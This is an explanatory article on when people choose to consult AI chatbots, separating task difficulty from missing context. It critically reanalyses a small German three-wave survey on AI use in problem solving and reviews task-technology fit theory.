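# Selective delegation to AI: how task difficulty, structure and context affect when people ask for help

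## What selective delegation means

Selective delegation is choosing to use an AI system for some kinds of task and not for others. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study it because general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT largely leave users to work out which tasks are worth bringing to them. Unlike a pocket calculator, which only does arithmetic, a chatbot accepts a sum, a question about a lease and a request for advice about a friend through the same text box, and gives a fluent answer to each.

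Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) proposed in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* that people consult AI most on tasks that are difficult but well structured, and less on simple tasks and on complex tasks that call for judgment about context. Use would follow an inverted U, rising and then falling as difficulty increases. They explained this pattern by task-technology fit, the degree to which a tool's functions match what a task and its user require. They used this account to interpret a small three-wave survey of students and staff at a German institute of technology.

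### The claim in three parts

The proposition bundles together three statements:

1. People use AI less on simple tasks than on difficult ones.
2. People use AI most on tasks that are difficult and well structured, meaning that the goal, the allowed steps and the test of success all appear in the task itself.
3. People use AI less on context-dependent tasks, meaning tasks whose right answer turns on facts about people, places, history or aims that the task statement leaves out.

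Testing the claim about simple tasks requires varying difficulty while keeping structure the same, for instance by comparing short sums with long calculations. Testing the claim about context requires keeping difficulty the same while varying how much the task statement omits. Either claim could be true without the other. Use might rise with difficulty and keep rising through the contextual tasks, or people might ask about everything, including easy sums, except personal and office matters. The peak in the middle is harder to establish than either claim because it ranks one kind of task above all the others, which requires comparing every kind in the same group of people.

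All three statements are relative. If six people in ten used AI for contextual tasks and nine in ten used it for difficult exercises, the claim would still hold, though it would be odd to describe the six as holding back. The pattern could also have several causes, such as poor fit, an employer's rules, or people wanting to keep certain tasks for themselves.

### Difficulty and structure

The standard argument against ranking all tasks on a single scale from easy to hard, with contextual tasks at the far end, comes from Herbert Simon, who worked on both human problem solving and early AI programs. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) listed six characteristics and called a problem well structured to the extent that it has some or all of them. First, there is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Second, the solver can represent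 the starting point, the goal and every state in between. Third, the solver can represent the permitted moves from one state to the next. Fourth, any knowledge the solver might pick up along the way fits into that same representation. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the world, the representation accurately predicts the effects of each action. Sixth, all of this takes only a practical amount of computation and search.

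Simon's main example of a problem that doesn't meet these criteria is designing a house. The architect starts with no definite test of a good design. The range of possible materials has no clear limit (Simon's list includes ice and camel's hides), and a new idea can change the problem halfway through. Even a finished plan predicts the building imperfectly, and Simon mentions Frank Lloyd Wright's leaking roofs as an example.

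The first five characteristics don't depend on how much effort a task takes. Everyone who tries to prove a theorem in formal logic may fail, but a mechanical proof checker can still check whether a proposed proof is correct. The sixth characteristic, practicable computation, does depend on difficulty. Simon's example is chess. A best move exists in principle, but the search is so large that players and programs have to rely on a rough estimate of how good a position is, and the problem's clean definition is no longer much use to them. He concluded that structure is a matter of degree and depends partly on the power of the solver. Difficulty and structure are therefore distinct but not fully independent, and a task can look better structured to a strong solver than to a weak one.

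The narrower definition in the list of three statements works better for testing the claim about AI use because it leaves out the sixth characteristic. Structure then depends on what the task statement contains, and difficulty depends on how much effort the task takes and how often people fail at it. Perceived difficulty, or how hard the task seems to the person facing it, is the kind of difficulty that matters most for a choice made before work starts. Doshi and Moore (2025) similarly apply Simon's distinction to generative AI in *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*. Their eight dimensions of work shared between a person and an AI system include how well defined a task is, but not how difficult it is. Sorting a list is near the well-defined end, and developing a representation of a business strategy is near the other.

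Two levels of difficulty and two kinds of task give four combinations.

| Task | Difficulty | Where the needed facts are | Use expected under the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up a short bill | Low | In the task | Lower |
| A linear-programming exercise | High for most people | In the task | Highest |
| Choosing a gift for a colleague | Low | Mostly outside the task | Lower |
| Deciding whether to reorganise a team | High | Mostly outside the task | Lower |

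Linear programming means finding the best value of some quantity, such as profit, under several limits. Suppose a workshop earns 40 euros on a table and 30 on a chair. A table takes 4 boards and 2 hours, a chair takes 2 boards and 3 hours, and the workshop has 40 boards and 36 hours. With *x* tables and *y* chairs, the task is to maximize 40*x* + 30*y* while keeping 4*x* + 2*y* at or below 40, 2*x* + 3*y* at or below 36, and both numbers at or above zero. The best answer always lies at a corner of the region that these limits enclose. Making 10 tables and no chairs earns 400 euros, and making 12 chairs and no tables earns 360. The best corner is 6 tables and 8 chairs, which uses all the boards and hours and earns 480. Many people would find this problem hard to set up, but its statement contains every fact they need, and they can check the answer by hand.

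Choosing a gift for a colleague is easy by comparison. It takes a few minutes and a mistake does little harm. But a good choice depends on details that no one would think to write down, such as that she has given up alcohol, that she received a scarf from the same people last year, or that anything expensive would embarrass her. Deciding whether to reorganise a team also depends on unwritten details, and it is harder. The manager has to weigh reporting lines, workloads and deadlines that all affect one another. The answer also depends on who can work with whom, why the last reorganisation failed, and perhaps what the manager privately wants. Nobody can look up afterwards whether the decision was correct.

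A single scale of difficulty hides the case of the gift. If people seldom asked AI about it, the reason could be either that the task is easy or that the context is missing, and low use alone would not show which. If they asked about it often, missing context could hardly be enough to deter them. The gift is also relevant to the peak, because a peak requires the linear-programming exercise to attract more use than each of the gift, the bill and the reorganisation.

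An ill-structured task does not necessarily depend on context. A student told to compose a fugue has a very open problem, but does not need hidden facts about colleagues or office history to solve it. The last part of the claim concerns missing context, which is narrower than missing structure.

### Two senses of "complex"

Much of the confusion about the claim comes from the word "complex", which has two senses. A task can be complex because it has many interacting steps, so that a change in one forces changes in others, or because its description leaves out facts that the answer depends on. A linear-programming exercise with forty products is complex only in the first sense. The gift is complex only in the second, and most people would not call it complex at all. The reorganisation is complex in both senses, which is probably why it comes to mind so readily as an example.

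The mixing is old and still common. Simon quotes the psychologist Walter Reitman, who observed that many problems people would consider complex "include very few constraints as given" and used the fugue as his example. In *AdvisorX* (2025), a study of a chatbot for university advising, one adviser said that an answer with several bullet points already shows how complicated a student's situation is, and that the student should then talk to a person. The number of bullet points measures how many parts the answer has, but whether the student needs a human adviser may depend more on what the chatbot hasn't learned about the student.

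Hümmer and colleagues use "complex" in both senses. They apply it to a probability question about two dependent draws and to a linear-programming exercise, both of which are complete as stated. But when they interpret people's caution about complex problems in general, they refer to ambiguity, interdependence and high stakes. (Stakes are a separate matter, since a simple sum on a prescription can have very high ones.) Someone who brings the linear-programming exercise to ChatGPT would then be evidence against the claim if we call the exercise complex, and evidence for it if we call the exercise difficult and well structured. We can avoid this contradiction by reserving the last part of the claim for tasks with missing context, and counting long exercises with complete statements as difficult and well structured.

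A large task may still combine both kinds. Simon described an architect's work as ill structured overall but well structured in its parts, because the architect keeps breaking it into smaller problems, such as designing a heating system that must hold a given temperature. Similarly, a manager can ask an AI system to compare the salary costs of three team layouts, then choose between them without its help. Two managers who both did this might answer differently when asked in a questionnaire whether they use AI for complex problems.

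### Asking, handing over and relying

"Use" can mean either consultation, which is asking an AI system for help with a task while keeping control of the final answer, or delegation, which is handing the system all or part of the task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) distinguish the two by who has authority over the decision. Someone who asks for itinerary ideas is consulting the system if they then edit or discard its suggestions, and delegating if they let its answer stand without revision. By this standard, the name "selective delegation" is slightly inaccurate, because Hümmer and colleagues gave it to a proposition about consultation.

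*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that people were more willing to consult an AI than to let it act for them. In the study, 121 people in the United States and Britain read advice on everyday dilemmas from three AI advisers. For new tasks, they then chose which adviser, if any, they would consult, allow to draft a message for their review, or allow to act on their behalf. They chose no adviser 12 percent of the time for consulting and 38 percent of the time for acting. The tasks were imagined, and many involved values and relationships, so the exact figures may not apply to tasks such as spreadsheet work. Still, people's reluctance to hand over a task is weak evidence that they would be reluctant to ask an AI about it.

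Reliance, by contrast, is whether a person follows advice after receiving it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats it as behaviour, the acceptance or rejection of advice case by case, and distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude towards the system. Much experimental work concerns reliance, and in much of it participants never decide whether to ask for help. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) sorts studies of AI-assisted medical decisions by whether the system presents its prediction along with the case, adds suggestions after the physician's first judgment, or waits until the physician requests help. Only the last arrangement involves a decision to ask that researchers could count.

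Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used the same six hard questions about visual details in films in two experiments. In one, participants could request AI advice on each question, and they did so 5.27 times out of six on average, or 4.53 times when their pay depended on accuracy. In the next, the advice appeared automatically. That experiment can show how advice changes people's answers, but not how often they ask for it, because nobody had to ask. The earlier experiment did measure requests, but it shows little about whether people ask more on some kinds of task than others, because every question was of one kind.

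An experiment's label does not always match the behaviour it measured. Biswas and colleagues describe theirs as a study of accepting the AI's output, which sounds like reliance. But participants chose, before seeing the AI's output, whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. That is much closer to selective delegation, although participants could not ask for help and then decide.

### Cognitive offloading and calibration

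Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside one's head to reduce the mental work of a task, such as writing a shopping list or counting on one's fingers. With an AI system, a person can offload reasoning as well as memory, for example by having it set up the workshop problem as a pair of inequalities. Consultation and delegation can both reduce mental work, but they don't always. Someone who solves the exercise alone and then asks a chatbot to check the result has taken on extra work, at least for the moment. People who favour offloading usually argue that it frees attention for other parts of a problem, while critics usually worry that it removes the practice through which people learn. The wish to save mental effort could explain why people use AI on demanding tasks, but it does not obviously explain why use would fall again on the hardest contextual tasks, unless describing the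 context to the system is itself a large part of the work.

Calibration is how closely people's beliefs about performance match actual performance. A person who feels 80 percent sure of each of ten answers, and gets eight right, is well calibrated on those ten. Someone deciding whether to ask an AI system relies on two beliefs, how likely they are to succeed alone and how likely the system is to be right, and either can be wrong on its own. A person who overrates their own arithmetic will skip help that would have caught a mistake, and a person who overrates the system will bring it questions that it answers badly. People can therefore be consistent about which tasks they delegate and still choose the wrong ones. A manager who always asks about calculations and never about team matters is selective, but whether those are the right tasks to share and to keep depends on how well the manager's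 beliefs match what the manager and the system can each do.

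## The three-wave survey that reported the pattern

Between January and July 2025, a team at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany asked students and staff how they solve problems and when they turn to AI. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence and Culture* (Hümmer, Shyiramunda and Cummings-Koether, 2025) describes the plan to run the same online questionnaire in three waves: 29 January to 19 February, 4 to 16 April, and 25 June to 9 July. Twenty-one people answered in wave 1, 36 in wave 2 and 23 in wave 3. The inverted U that Hümmer and colleagues reported in January 2026 comes mainly from one question in wave 3.

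### Who answered

The team recruited respondents through emails, lectures and LinkedIn, and in wave 3 also through the institute's Facebook page. The result was a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach and willing to answer. In the methodology paper, Hümmer and colleagues warned that people already interested in AI might be over-represented. In wave 3, all 23 respondents used ChatGPT and 22 used AI every day, so we can learn little from the survey about people who seldom use AI.

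The respondents also changed between waves, since people could skip a wave or join late. The published results describe each wave as a group and don't track individuals across waves. Students made up 43 percent of the first wave and 61 percent of the third. Women made up 33 percent of the second wave and 61 percent of the third. The share using AI daily rose from 52 to 64 to 96 percent. That rise may come partly from people changing their habits over five months and partly from different people answering. The same uncertainty applies to every other change between waves.

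The original plan included significance tests and multilevel models, which account for repeated answers from the same person. The results papers contain neither. Hümmer and colleagues explain that this was a pilot study and report only descriptive figures such as counts, percentages and averages. This is reasonable with groups this small, but it leaves open whether chance could easily have produced the peak.

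### One peak in three waves

The inverted U comes from a survey question about whether people use AI for simple, difficult and complex problems. Respondents could tick more than one kind, or "does not apply". The table shows the published percentages and the number of people each implies.

| Wave | Simple | Difficult | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (21 people) | 61.9% (13) | 52.4% (11) | 47.6% (10) |
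| 2 (36 people) | 58.0% (21) | 52.8% (19) | 44.4% (16) |
| 3 (23 people) | 56.5% (13) | 73.9% (17) | 47.8% (11) |

In the first two waves, use of AI was highest for simple problems, lower for difficult ones and lowest for complex ones. Use peaked at difficult problems only in wave 3, when the figure for them rose by 21 points while the other two barely changed. Across all three waves, people reported using AI for simple problems in 47 of the 80 questionnaires, for difficult problems also in 47, and for complex problems in 37. The only part of the pattern that appears in every wave is that use was lower for complex problems than for difficult ones, and in wave 1 the difference was a single person.

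Hümmer and colleagues interpret the change in wave 3 as "strategic maturation", meaning that people had learned where AI helps them most. If they are right, the last wave is the best guide, because people were still experimenting in the earlier ones. But this explanation requires the same people to have changed their behaviour, which the group figures can't show. Supporting it would also require the peak to appear again in a fourth wave or another sample.

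The question also records whether people use AI for a kind of problem, but not how often. Someone who asks about simple problems twenty times a day and about a difficult one once a month would tick both boxes. The published descriptions of the question don't define "simple", "difficult" and "complex", and people understood the words differently. When the 23 respondents in wave 3 rated the same profit problem, 4 called it simple, 5 called it difficult and 14 called it complex.

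### Can 23 people show a peak?

The team did not run McNemar's test, but the published counts are enough to calculate it, so the calculations here are not from the papers. The test compares two yes-or-no answers from the same people, such as whether each person uses AI for difficult problems and whether they use it for simple ones. It counts only people who said yes to one and no to the other, because people who gave the same answer to both don't help show which kind of problem attracts more use. If both kinds attract equal use, each person counted is equally likely to lean either way, like a fair coin. The exact version of the test calculates the probability that fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as the people did.

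We don't know how each person answered both questions. In wave 3, 17 people said yes for difficult problems and 13 for simple ones, so those who said yes only for difficult problems must outnumber those who said yes only for simple problems by four. The most favourable split for the claim is 4 to 0. If difficulty made no difference, a split that uneven in either direction would occur with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Other possible splits are weaker evidence, with *p* = 0.22 for 5 to 1 and *p* = 0.29 for 6 to 2. With these totals, no combination of answers from the 23 people could show a significant difference between difficult and simple problems.

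Difficult problems were ahead of complex ones by six people, 17 to 11. The most favourable split, 6 to 0, gives 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031, which passes the threshold, but the next, 7 to 1, fails it at 0.070.

Only one person ticked "does not apply", so the other 22 presumably used AI for at least one kind of problem. Seventeen of them used it for difficult problems, so the remaining five used it for simple problems, complex problems or both. A 6 to 0 split would mean that nobody used AI for complex problems without also using it for difficult ones, so all five would have used it only for simple problems. The split between difficult and simple problems would then be 9 to 5, which is not significant (*p* = 0.42). Since the fall from difficult to complex problems is significant only with a 6 to 0 split, that fall and the rise from simple to difficult problems cannot both be significant.

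Even the *p* of 0.031 would not be significant after correcting for two comparisons. In its methodology paper, the team planned to use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers run several tests. Because one of the two tests can't pass, the other would need a *p* of 0.025 or less.

These results show that the sample is too small to tell whether the peak is real. If 230 people had answered in the same percentages, both differences would be statistically significant no matter how the individual answers combined.

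### Four problems in mathematics

The questionnaire also included four problems to solve, the same ones in each wave. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, November 2025), a paper on wave 3, describes them.

Problem 1 asks for 20 percent of 150. Problem 2 is about identifying a right angle in a triangle, which can be done with the Pythagorean theorem. The triangle has a right angle if the squares of the two shorter sides add up to the square of the longest. Problem 3 asks for a probability over two draws in which the first affects the second, as when someone takes two balls from a bag without putting the first one back.

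Problem 4 asks for the most profitable mix of two products. The published profits imply that a unit of A earns 50 and a unit of B earns 30. Total output can't exceed 100 units, and output of B can't exceed output of A by more than 20. The best plan is to make 100 units of A and none of B, for a profit of 5,000. Many people chose 80 of A and 20 of B, which earns 4,600. Huemmer and colleagues suggest that they misread the limit on B or felt that both products belonged in the plan. Reading the limit as "make 20 units of B" would lead to that answer.

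People rated the difficulty of each problem, said whether they would consult ChatGPT about it, and reported whether they had. The table compares the share who rated each problem simple with the share who reported asking ChatGPT.

| Problem | Wave 1: simple | Wave 1: asked | Wave 2: simple | Wave 2: asked | Wave 3: simple | Wave 3: asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Percentage | 100.0% | 0.0% | 97.1% | 11.0% | 100.0% | 4.5% |
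| 2. Triangle | 55.0% | 26.3% | 54.3% | 25.0% | 39.1% | 43.5% |
| 3. Probability | 15.0% | 72.2% | 27.8% | 48.1% | 17.4% | 59.1% |
| 4. Profit | 31.6% | 41.2% | 41.2% | 44.0% | 17.4% | 63.6% |

In wave 3, reported use rises all the way to the profit problem, but the share of people who said they *would* ask ChatGPT peaks at the probability problem, with figures of 4.3, 39.1, 69.6 and 52.2 percent. Sixteen people said they would ask about probability and 12 about profit, but about 13 and 14 reported that they had asked. Huemmer and colleagues attribute the differences to rounding and to varying numbers of responses, which could hardly lower the probability figure by ten points and raise the profit figure by eleven. Perhaps some people changed their minds once they started on the problems, or answered one of the questions carelessly. The final increase in reported use is a difference of about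 one person, so it is safer to conclude that people asked about the two hardest problems equally often.

The interpretation depends on whether one looks at intended or reported use. In the January paper, Hümmer and colleagues suggest that the modest 52.2 percent figure for intended use on problem 4 in wave 3 may reflect hesitation about using AI on "genuinely complex problems". Reported use shows no sign of such hesitation. Elsewhere they describe consultation on problem 4 as growing from 44.4 to 63.6 percent, which compares intentions in wave 1 with reported use in wave 3. Intentions alone grew from 44.4 to 52.2 percent, and reported use alone from 41.2 to 63.6 percent.

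In every wave, the fewer people rated a problem simple, the more people asked ChatGPT about it. In wave 3, the probability and profit problems tied on simplicity, and use was nearly equal too. This pattern could explain why use dipped at problem 4, the profit problem, in the first two waves. The researchers ranked that problem as the most complex, so the dip looks like the right-hand side of an inverted U. But in wave 1, twice as many people rated it simple as did the probability problem. Slightly more people also rated it complex (31.6 percent against 25.0), so opinions were divided. The published tables don't connect each person's rating with that person's use of ChatGPT, so they can't show whether people asked more when they found a problem harder.

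All four problems contain every fact needed to solve them, so they differ mainly in difficulty. The answers support the claim about simple tasks, but not a drop in AI use on the hardest problems. Problem 4 counts as difficult and well structured, so the claim predicts heavy AI use there.

Wave 3 also asked people to describe in their own words how they approach each kind of problem. Of the 18 answers printed for simple problems, 6 mention ChatGPT. ChatGPT or AI is mentioned in 10 of 18 answers for difficult problems and 11 of 17 for complex problems. This count is rough, because some people left the question blank and a mention can mean anything from a first step to a last check, but it shows no fall for complex problems. The tick boxes and stated intentions in this wave peak in the middle, while reported use and the written answers do not.

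### Simple problems and a simple sum

More than half of the people in wave 3 said that they use AI for simple problems, but only one of the 23 would have asked ChatGPT to calculate 20 percent of 150. Both answers can be true, because a person could tick the box if they use AI for just one kind of simple problem, which might be rewording an email or looking up a country's capital. In the same wave, 65 percent said that they use AI for "regular works" and 70 percent for checking correctness. One person described dealing with a simple problem as "Think and secure with chatgpt or go straight to chatgpt".

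Most of these people, by contrast, could work out the sum in less time than it takes to type the question. The survey was also clearly about problem solving, which may have encouraged them to do it themselves. The result suggests that people don't bother to ask when the answer is immediate. They don't seem to avoid AI for easy tasks in general, since 13 of these people said they use it for such tasks. One yes among 23 is also a poor basis for estimating how often people hand over arithmetic. Thum and Papenmeier studied that choice with 198 people in *Cognitive Offloading in the Age of AI*.

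Distrust of the AI probably doesn't explain the low use on the sum. In wave 3, 18 of 23 people thought that all or most AI results on simple problems are correct, compared with 16 of 22 for difficult problems and 10 of 22 for complex ones. If people chose by expected accuracy alone, they would use AI most on simple problems and least on complex ones, as in the first two waves. A peak in the middle means that something else reduces use on simple problems, such as having little to gain from asking. Any explanation based on task-technology fit has to include that factor as well as the AI's accuracy.

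### What people believed about their answers

Much of the January paper concerns whether people can judge the answers they get, which Hümmer and colleagues measure in two ways. The belief-performance gap is the percentage of people who think their answer is correct minus the percentage whose answer is correct. A positive gap suggests overconfidence. The proof-belief gap is the percentage who say they could prove their answer correct minus the percentage who think it is correct. A negative gap suggests that people accept answers they couldn't verify. The wave 3 figures follow, including two cases in which the papers print conflicting values.

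| Problem | Think it is correct | Could prove it | Actually correct | Belief-performance gap | Proof-belief gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Percentage | 100.0% | 90.9% | 95.2% or 90.5% | +4.8 or +9.5 | −9.1 |
| 2. Triangle | 93.8% | 81.0% | 81.0% | +12.8 | −12.8 |
| 3. Probability | 88.2% | 71.4% | 66.7% | +21.5 | −16.8 |
| 4. Profit | 93.8% | 80.0% | 47.8% or 13.0% | +46.0 or +80.8 | −13.8 |

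Taken at face value, these numbers would mean that people turn to AI on the problems where they are worst at recognising a wrong answer. The paper calls this a "verification bottleneck", because the hard part of the work becomes checking an answer rather than producing one. People's general ratings of their own ability are consistent with this. In wave 3, 86 percent felt able to check answers to simple problems, 68 percent to difficult ones and 59 percent to complex ones.

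The conflicting accuracy figures for problem 4 are the easiest difficulty to resolve. In the November paper, Huemmer and colleagues count 11 correct answers out of 23, or 47.8 percent, but the table of gaps lists 13.0 percent, which would be 3 out of 23. The abstract's 80.8-point gap is based on the lower figure. In January they used 47.8 percent and a gap of 46.0 points in the text but left 13.0 percent and 80.8 points in a summary table. The higher accuracy is almost certainly correct, because the four problems add up to the published total of 60 correct answers only if problem 4 has 11.

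A deeper problem is that the published results don't separate people who used ChatGPT from people who didn't when reporting accuracy. On problem 4, about 14 of the 23 reported using it. If all 11 correct answers came from those 14 people, their accuracy was 79 percent and the gap shrinks to about 15 points. If the nine others all answered correctly, only 2 of the 14 did, and the gap grows to almost 80 points. The published totals fit both cases. They also don't show whether ChatGPT gave wrong answers or people made their own mistakes after using it, because the researchers scored only the submitted answers.

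It is also unclear whose beliefs the table describes. According to a note in the November paper, the figures for belief and proof cover only those who consulted ChatGPT. That can't be right for problem 1, where only one person consulted it but 90.9 percent said they could prove their answer. On problem 2, about ten people consulted it, but the 93.8 percent who believed their answer must be 15 out of 16 if the group had 23 people or fewer. The 81.0 percent who could prove their answer corresponds to 17 out of 21. If so, more people said they could prove their answer than said they believed it, and the negative gap may exist only because fewer people answered the question about belief.

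Some overconfidence remains despite these objections. Apparently 15 people thought they were right on problem 4, but only 11 were, so at least four believed a wrong answer. We can't tell from the survey whether those answers came from ChatGPT.

Overall accuracy hardly changed across the waves, at 75.0, 76.1 and 72.3 percent, although people reported much more frequent use of AI in general. The paper discusses several possible explanations besides AI failing to help: the groups may have differed in ability, four problems may be too few to track skill, and weaker solvers may have been the ones who turned to AI. Missing answers add to the uncertainty. In wave 2, 31 people answered the percentage problem but only 15 answered the profit problem, and those who skipped it may well have found it hardest.

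### A proposition that followed the data

In the January paper, Hümmer and colleagues list selective delegation as the second of four propositions. They state it in the theory section, before the results, where readers would normally expect a prediction.

The earlier papers suggest that the team found the pattern in its data rather than predicting it. In November, Huemmer and colleagues introduced the peak at difficult problems with the words "Contrary to initial assumptions". The abstracts of the team's papers on the first two waves, both titled *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, had reported that consultation increased with the difficulty of the problem. The wave 2 abstract reports an increase from 11.1 percent on the simple task to 48.1 percent on probability and 44.0 percent on the profit problem. Neither abstract mentions that the tick-box responses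 had declined from simple to complex problems.

It's fine to form an idea from data, but the same data can't then be used to test it. If people used AI equally for three kinds of problem and only chance decided the order, the middle kind would rank first about a third of the time. The paper presents its propositions as a guide to interpreting the results and describes the findings as exploratory. Its wording is less careful elsewhere, for example when it refers to "definitive evidence" that the main challenge has moved from producing solutions to checking them.

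The proposition also covers "complex tasks requiring contextual judgment", which the survey did not measure. None of the four problems required such judgment, and the tick box referred to "complex" problems without mentioning missing information. Some respondents may have taken "complex" to mean office politics, and others long calculations. Hümmer and colleagues' explanation of the lower figure is therefore a guess about what respondents had in mind. The guess is plausible, but a direct test would need at least one problem like choosing a gift for a colleague.

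The authors acknowledge many of the survey's limits. Their participants probably knew more about AI than most people and had less to lose from a mistake than a doctor or an engineer would. The survey relied on self-reported confidence, had no control group, did not measure expertise, and asked about only one AI system in the problem-solving tasks. In the November paper, they add that nobody had calibrated the difficulty of the four problems, so a drop in accuracy from one to the next might reflect peculiarities of the questions. For future work, they recommend objective measures of whether people can check an answer, and studies of medical decisions, legal analysis and creative work.

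## What task-technology fit theory predicts

Hümmer and colleagues wrote that task-technology fit theory predicts the greatest performance gains when a tool's capabilities match a task's demands. They also used the theory to predict consultation, which is a different outcome. The theory has a better record of predicting performance. A student might do well whenever she uses a chatbot for statistics but still rarely use it.

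### The 1995 model

Goodhue and Thompson (1995), in *Task-Technology Fit and Individual Performance*, joined two lines of research on computer systems at work. One was about what makes people use a system, and the other was about how well a system has to suit the work before it helps. Their main assertion was that a technology improves someone's performance only if the person uses it and it fits the person's tasks. The model has four steps:

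1. The characteristics of the task, the technology and the person together determine fit. A database that suits an analyst who can write queries may be useless to a colleague who can't, even if both need the same figures.
2. Fit affects what the person expects to happen if they use the technology, such as finishing sooner or making fewer mistakes.
3. These expected consequences affect use, along with other influences such as the person's attitudes and social pressure.
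4. Fit and use together affect performance.

The full model was too large to test easily, so Goodhue and Thompson tested its core with data from over 600 people in two companies. They looked at how non-routine each person's tasks were and how much those tasks depended on other parts of the organisation, and also took job titles into account. To measure fit, they asked people to rate their systems on eight dimensions.

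| Dimension | Questions | What people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 6 | Whether data are current, relevant and detailed enough |
| Locatability | 4 | Whether it is easy to find data and tell what they mean |
| Authorisation | 2 | Whether people can get permission to see the data they need |
| Compatibility | 3 | Whether data from different sources are consistent |
| Ease of use and training | 4 | Whether systems are easy to use and training is available |
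| Production timeliness | 2 | Whether scheduled reports and jobs finish on time |
| Systems reliability | 3 | Whether systems keep running |
| Relationship with users | 10 | Whether the computer department understands and helps the business |

Many of these questions suit a company database better than a chatbot. Ten of the 34 are about the computer department, and none is about whether a system can set up a linear-programming exercise. The task measures also poorly match the claim about AI use, because they don't separate difficulty from missing context. A non-routine task could be a new kind of calculation that comes with all the necessary facts, or it could be settling a quarrel between two colleagues when nobody has written down what happened.

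### Fit predicts use poorly

In Goodhue and Thompson's data, fit explained 14 percent of the variance in perceived performance but only about 2 percent of the variance in use. Variance explained measures how much better we can guess one quantity once we know another. Suppose the number of times people use a system each month has a variance of 100, so guessing the average for everyone is typically off by 10. If fit ratings explain 2 percent of the variance, 98 is left and the typical error falls to 9.9, compared with 9.3 if they explain 14 percent. Even the result for performance is therefore modest, and it relies on people's own opinions of how much the systems helped them. Someone who likes a system may rate it highly on both fit and performance.

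Dishaw and Strong (1996), in *Using a General Task-Technology Fit Model to Assess Software Maintenance Tool Utilization*, found much the same for programmers' tools. Programmers in three firms filled in a questionnaire after finishing each of 74 projects. Eleven aspects of fit together explained 3 percent of the variance in tool use, which was not statistically significant. When Dishaw and Strong combined the eleven into four broader measures, these explained 18 percent, which was significant. But programmers used the tools less when they rated them higher on things like presentation and compatibility, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Dishaw and Strong concluded that "higher fit does not always lead to higher utilization".

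Goodhue and Thompson also found some negative relationships, and they suggested that use affects people's opinion of fit. This could easily happen with AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about statistics every day will come across more of its mistakes than someone who tried it once, and may rate it lower while using it more.

The 2 percent figure doesn't refute the claim about AI use. It compares different people, each rating systems for their work as a whole, while selective delegation is about one person choosing between tasks. Office systems might fit everyone's job about equally well, and everyone might still prefer a spreadsheet to a word processor for adding up a column. Employers' rules can also weaken the relationship, because people have to use some systems that fit badly. (Dishaw and Strong checked that their programmers were free to ignore the tools, so rules can't explain their result.)

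Later research supports other parts of the model more strongly. Staples and Seddon (2004), in *Testing the technology-to-performance chain model*, studied one setting where use was voluntary and one where it was mandatory. In both, they found strong support for an effect of fit on performance and on people's attitudes and beliefs about use. It is uncertain whether those beliefs affect what people do, and predicting when people will ask AI for help depends on that link.

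### Adding usefulness and ease of use

Another theory did better at predicting use. According to the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s, people use a technology if they think it is useful and easy to use. But the model has no measure of the task, so it can't explain much about why someone would use the same tool for one task and not another.

*Extending the technology acceptance model with task-technology fit constructs* (Dishaw and Strong, 1999) combined the two theories. It proposed that a good fit makes a tool seem easier to use and more useful, and also increases use directly. The combined model explained 51 percent of the variance in use, compared with 36 to 41 percent for the two models separately. In *Extending the Technology Acceptance Model* (Dishaw and Strong, 1997), which used data from 74 software projects, the combined model explained 23 percent,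 the acceptance model 16 percent and the fit model 10 percent. The combined model explained more both times, but the figures differ so much that we shouldn't expect 51 percent to hold for chatbots.

The 1999 model also assumes that people are less interested in using a given technology the more complex the task is. This seems to support the right-hand side of the inverted U, but on its own it implies that use is highest for simple tasks and falls steadily as complexity increases. The German survey found that order in its first two waves, and the inverted U's peak came from the third. Programmers' work can also be complex because a program has many interacting parts, even when no facts are missing.

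### From fit to an inverted U

Fit theory predicts a peak in the middle only if we also assume a ranking of how well AI fits each kind of task, with difficult, well-structured tasks at the top, and assume that users perceive this ranking correctly.

The ranking of tasks depends on what "fit" means. If a tool fits whenever it can do what the task requires, simple tasks would be at or near the top. Dishaw and Strong use a stricter standard, in which people choose the tool with the greatest net benefit and ignore any tool that doesn't offer enough advantage. By this standard, a chatbot can be a poor fit for a short sum even if it never makes a mistake. The theory needs this stricter meaning to explain the left-hand side of the inverted U, where people delegate easy tasks less often.

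An older version of the theory, by Zigurs and Buckland (1998), covers group support systems, which are software that helps people in a group share information and reach decisions. It sorts group tasks into five types and specifies how much of three kinds of support each type needs. *Information Quality as a Determinant of Task-Technology Fit in Using Communication Technology* (Park and Raven, 2015) summarises the five types. A simple task has one outcome and one way to reach it. A problem task has several possible ways to reach a solution, and a decision task has several possible outcomes. A judgment task involves conflicting demands or uncertainty. A fuzzy task has both several outcomes and several ways to reach them.

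| Task type | Communication between people | Structuring the process | Information processing | Mismatches with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | High | Low | Low | 2 |
| Problem | Low | Low | High | 0 |
| Decision | Low | High | High | 1 |
| Judgment | High | Low | High | 1 |
| Fuzzy | High | Medium | High | 2 |

The last column is an addition to Zigurs and Buckland's scheme. It is based on the assumption that a chatbot provides a lot of information processing and little of the other two kinds of support, and it counts the differences between that profile and each ideal. The chatbot fits problem tasks best and tasks on either side less well, which roughly matches the inverted U. This is probably the best argument for the inverted U from existing fit theory, because the ranking doesn't come from data on AI use.

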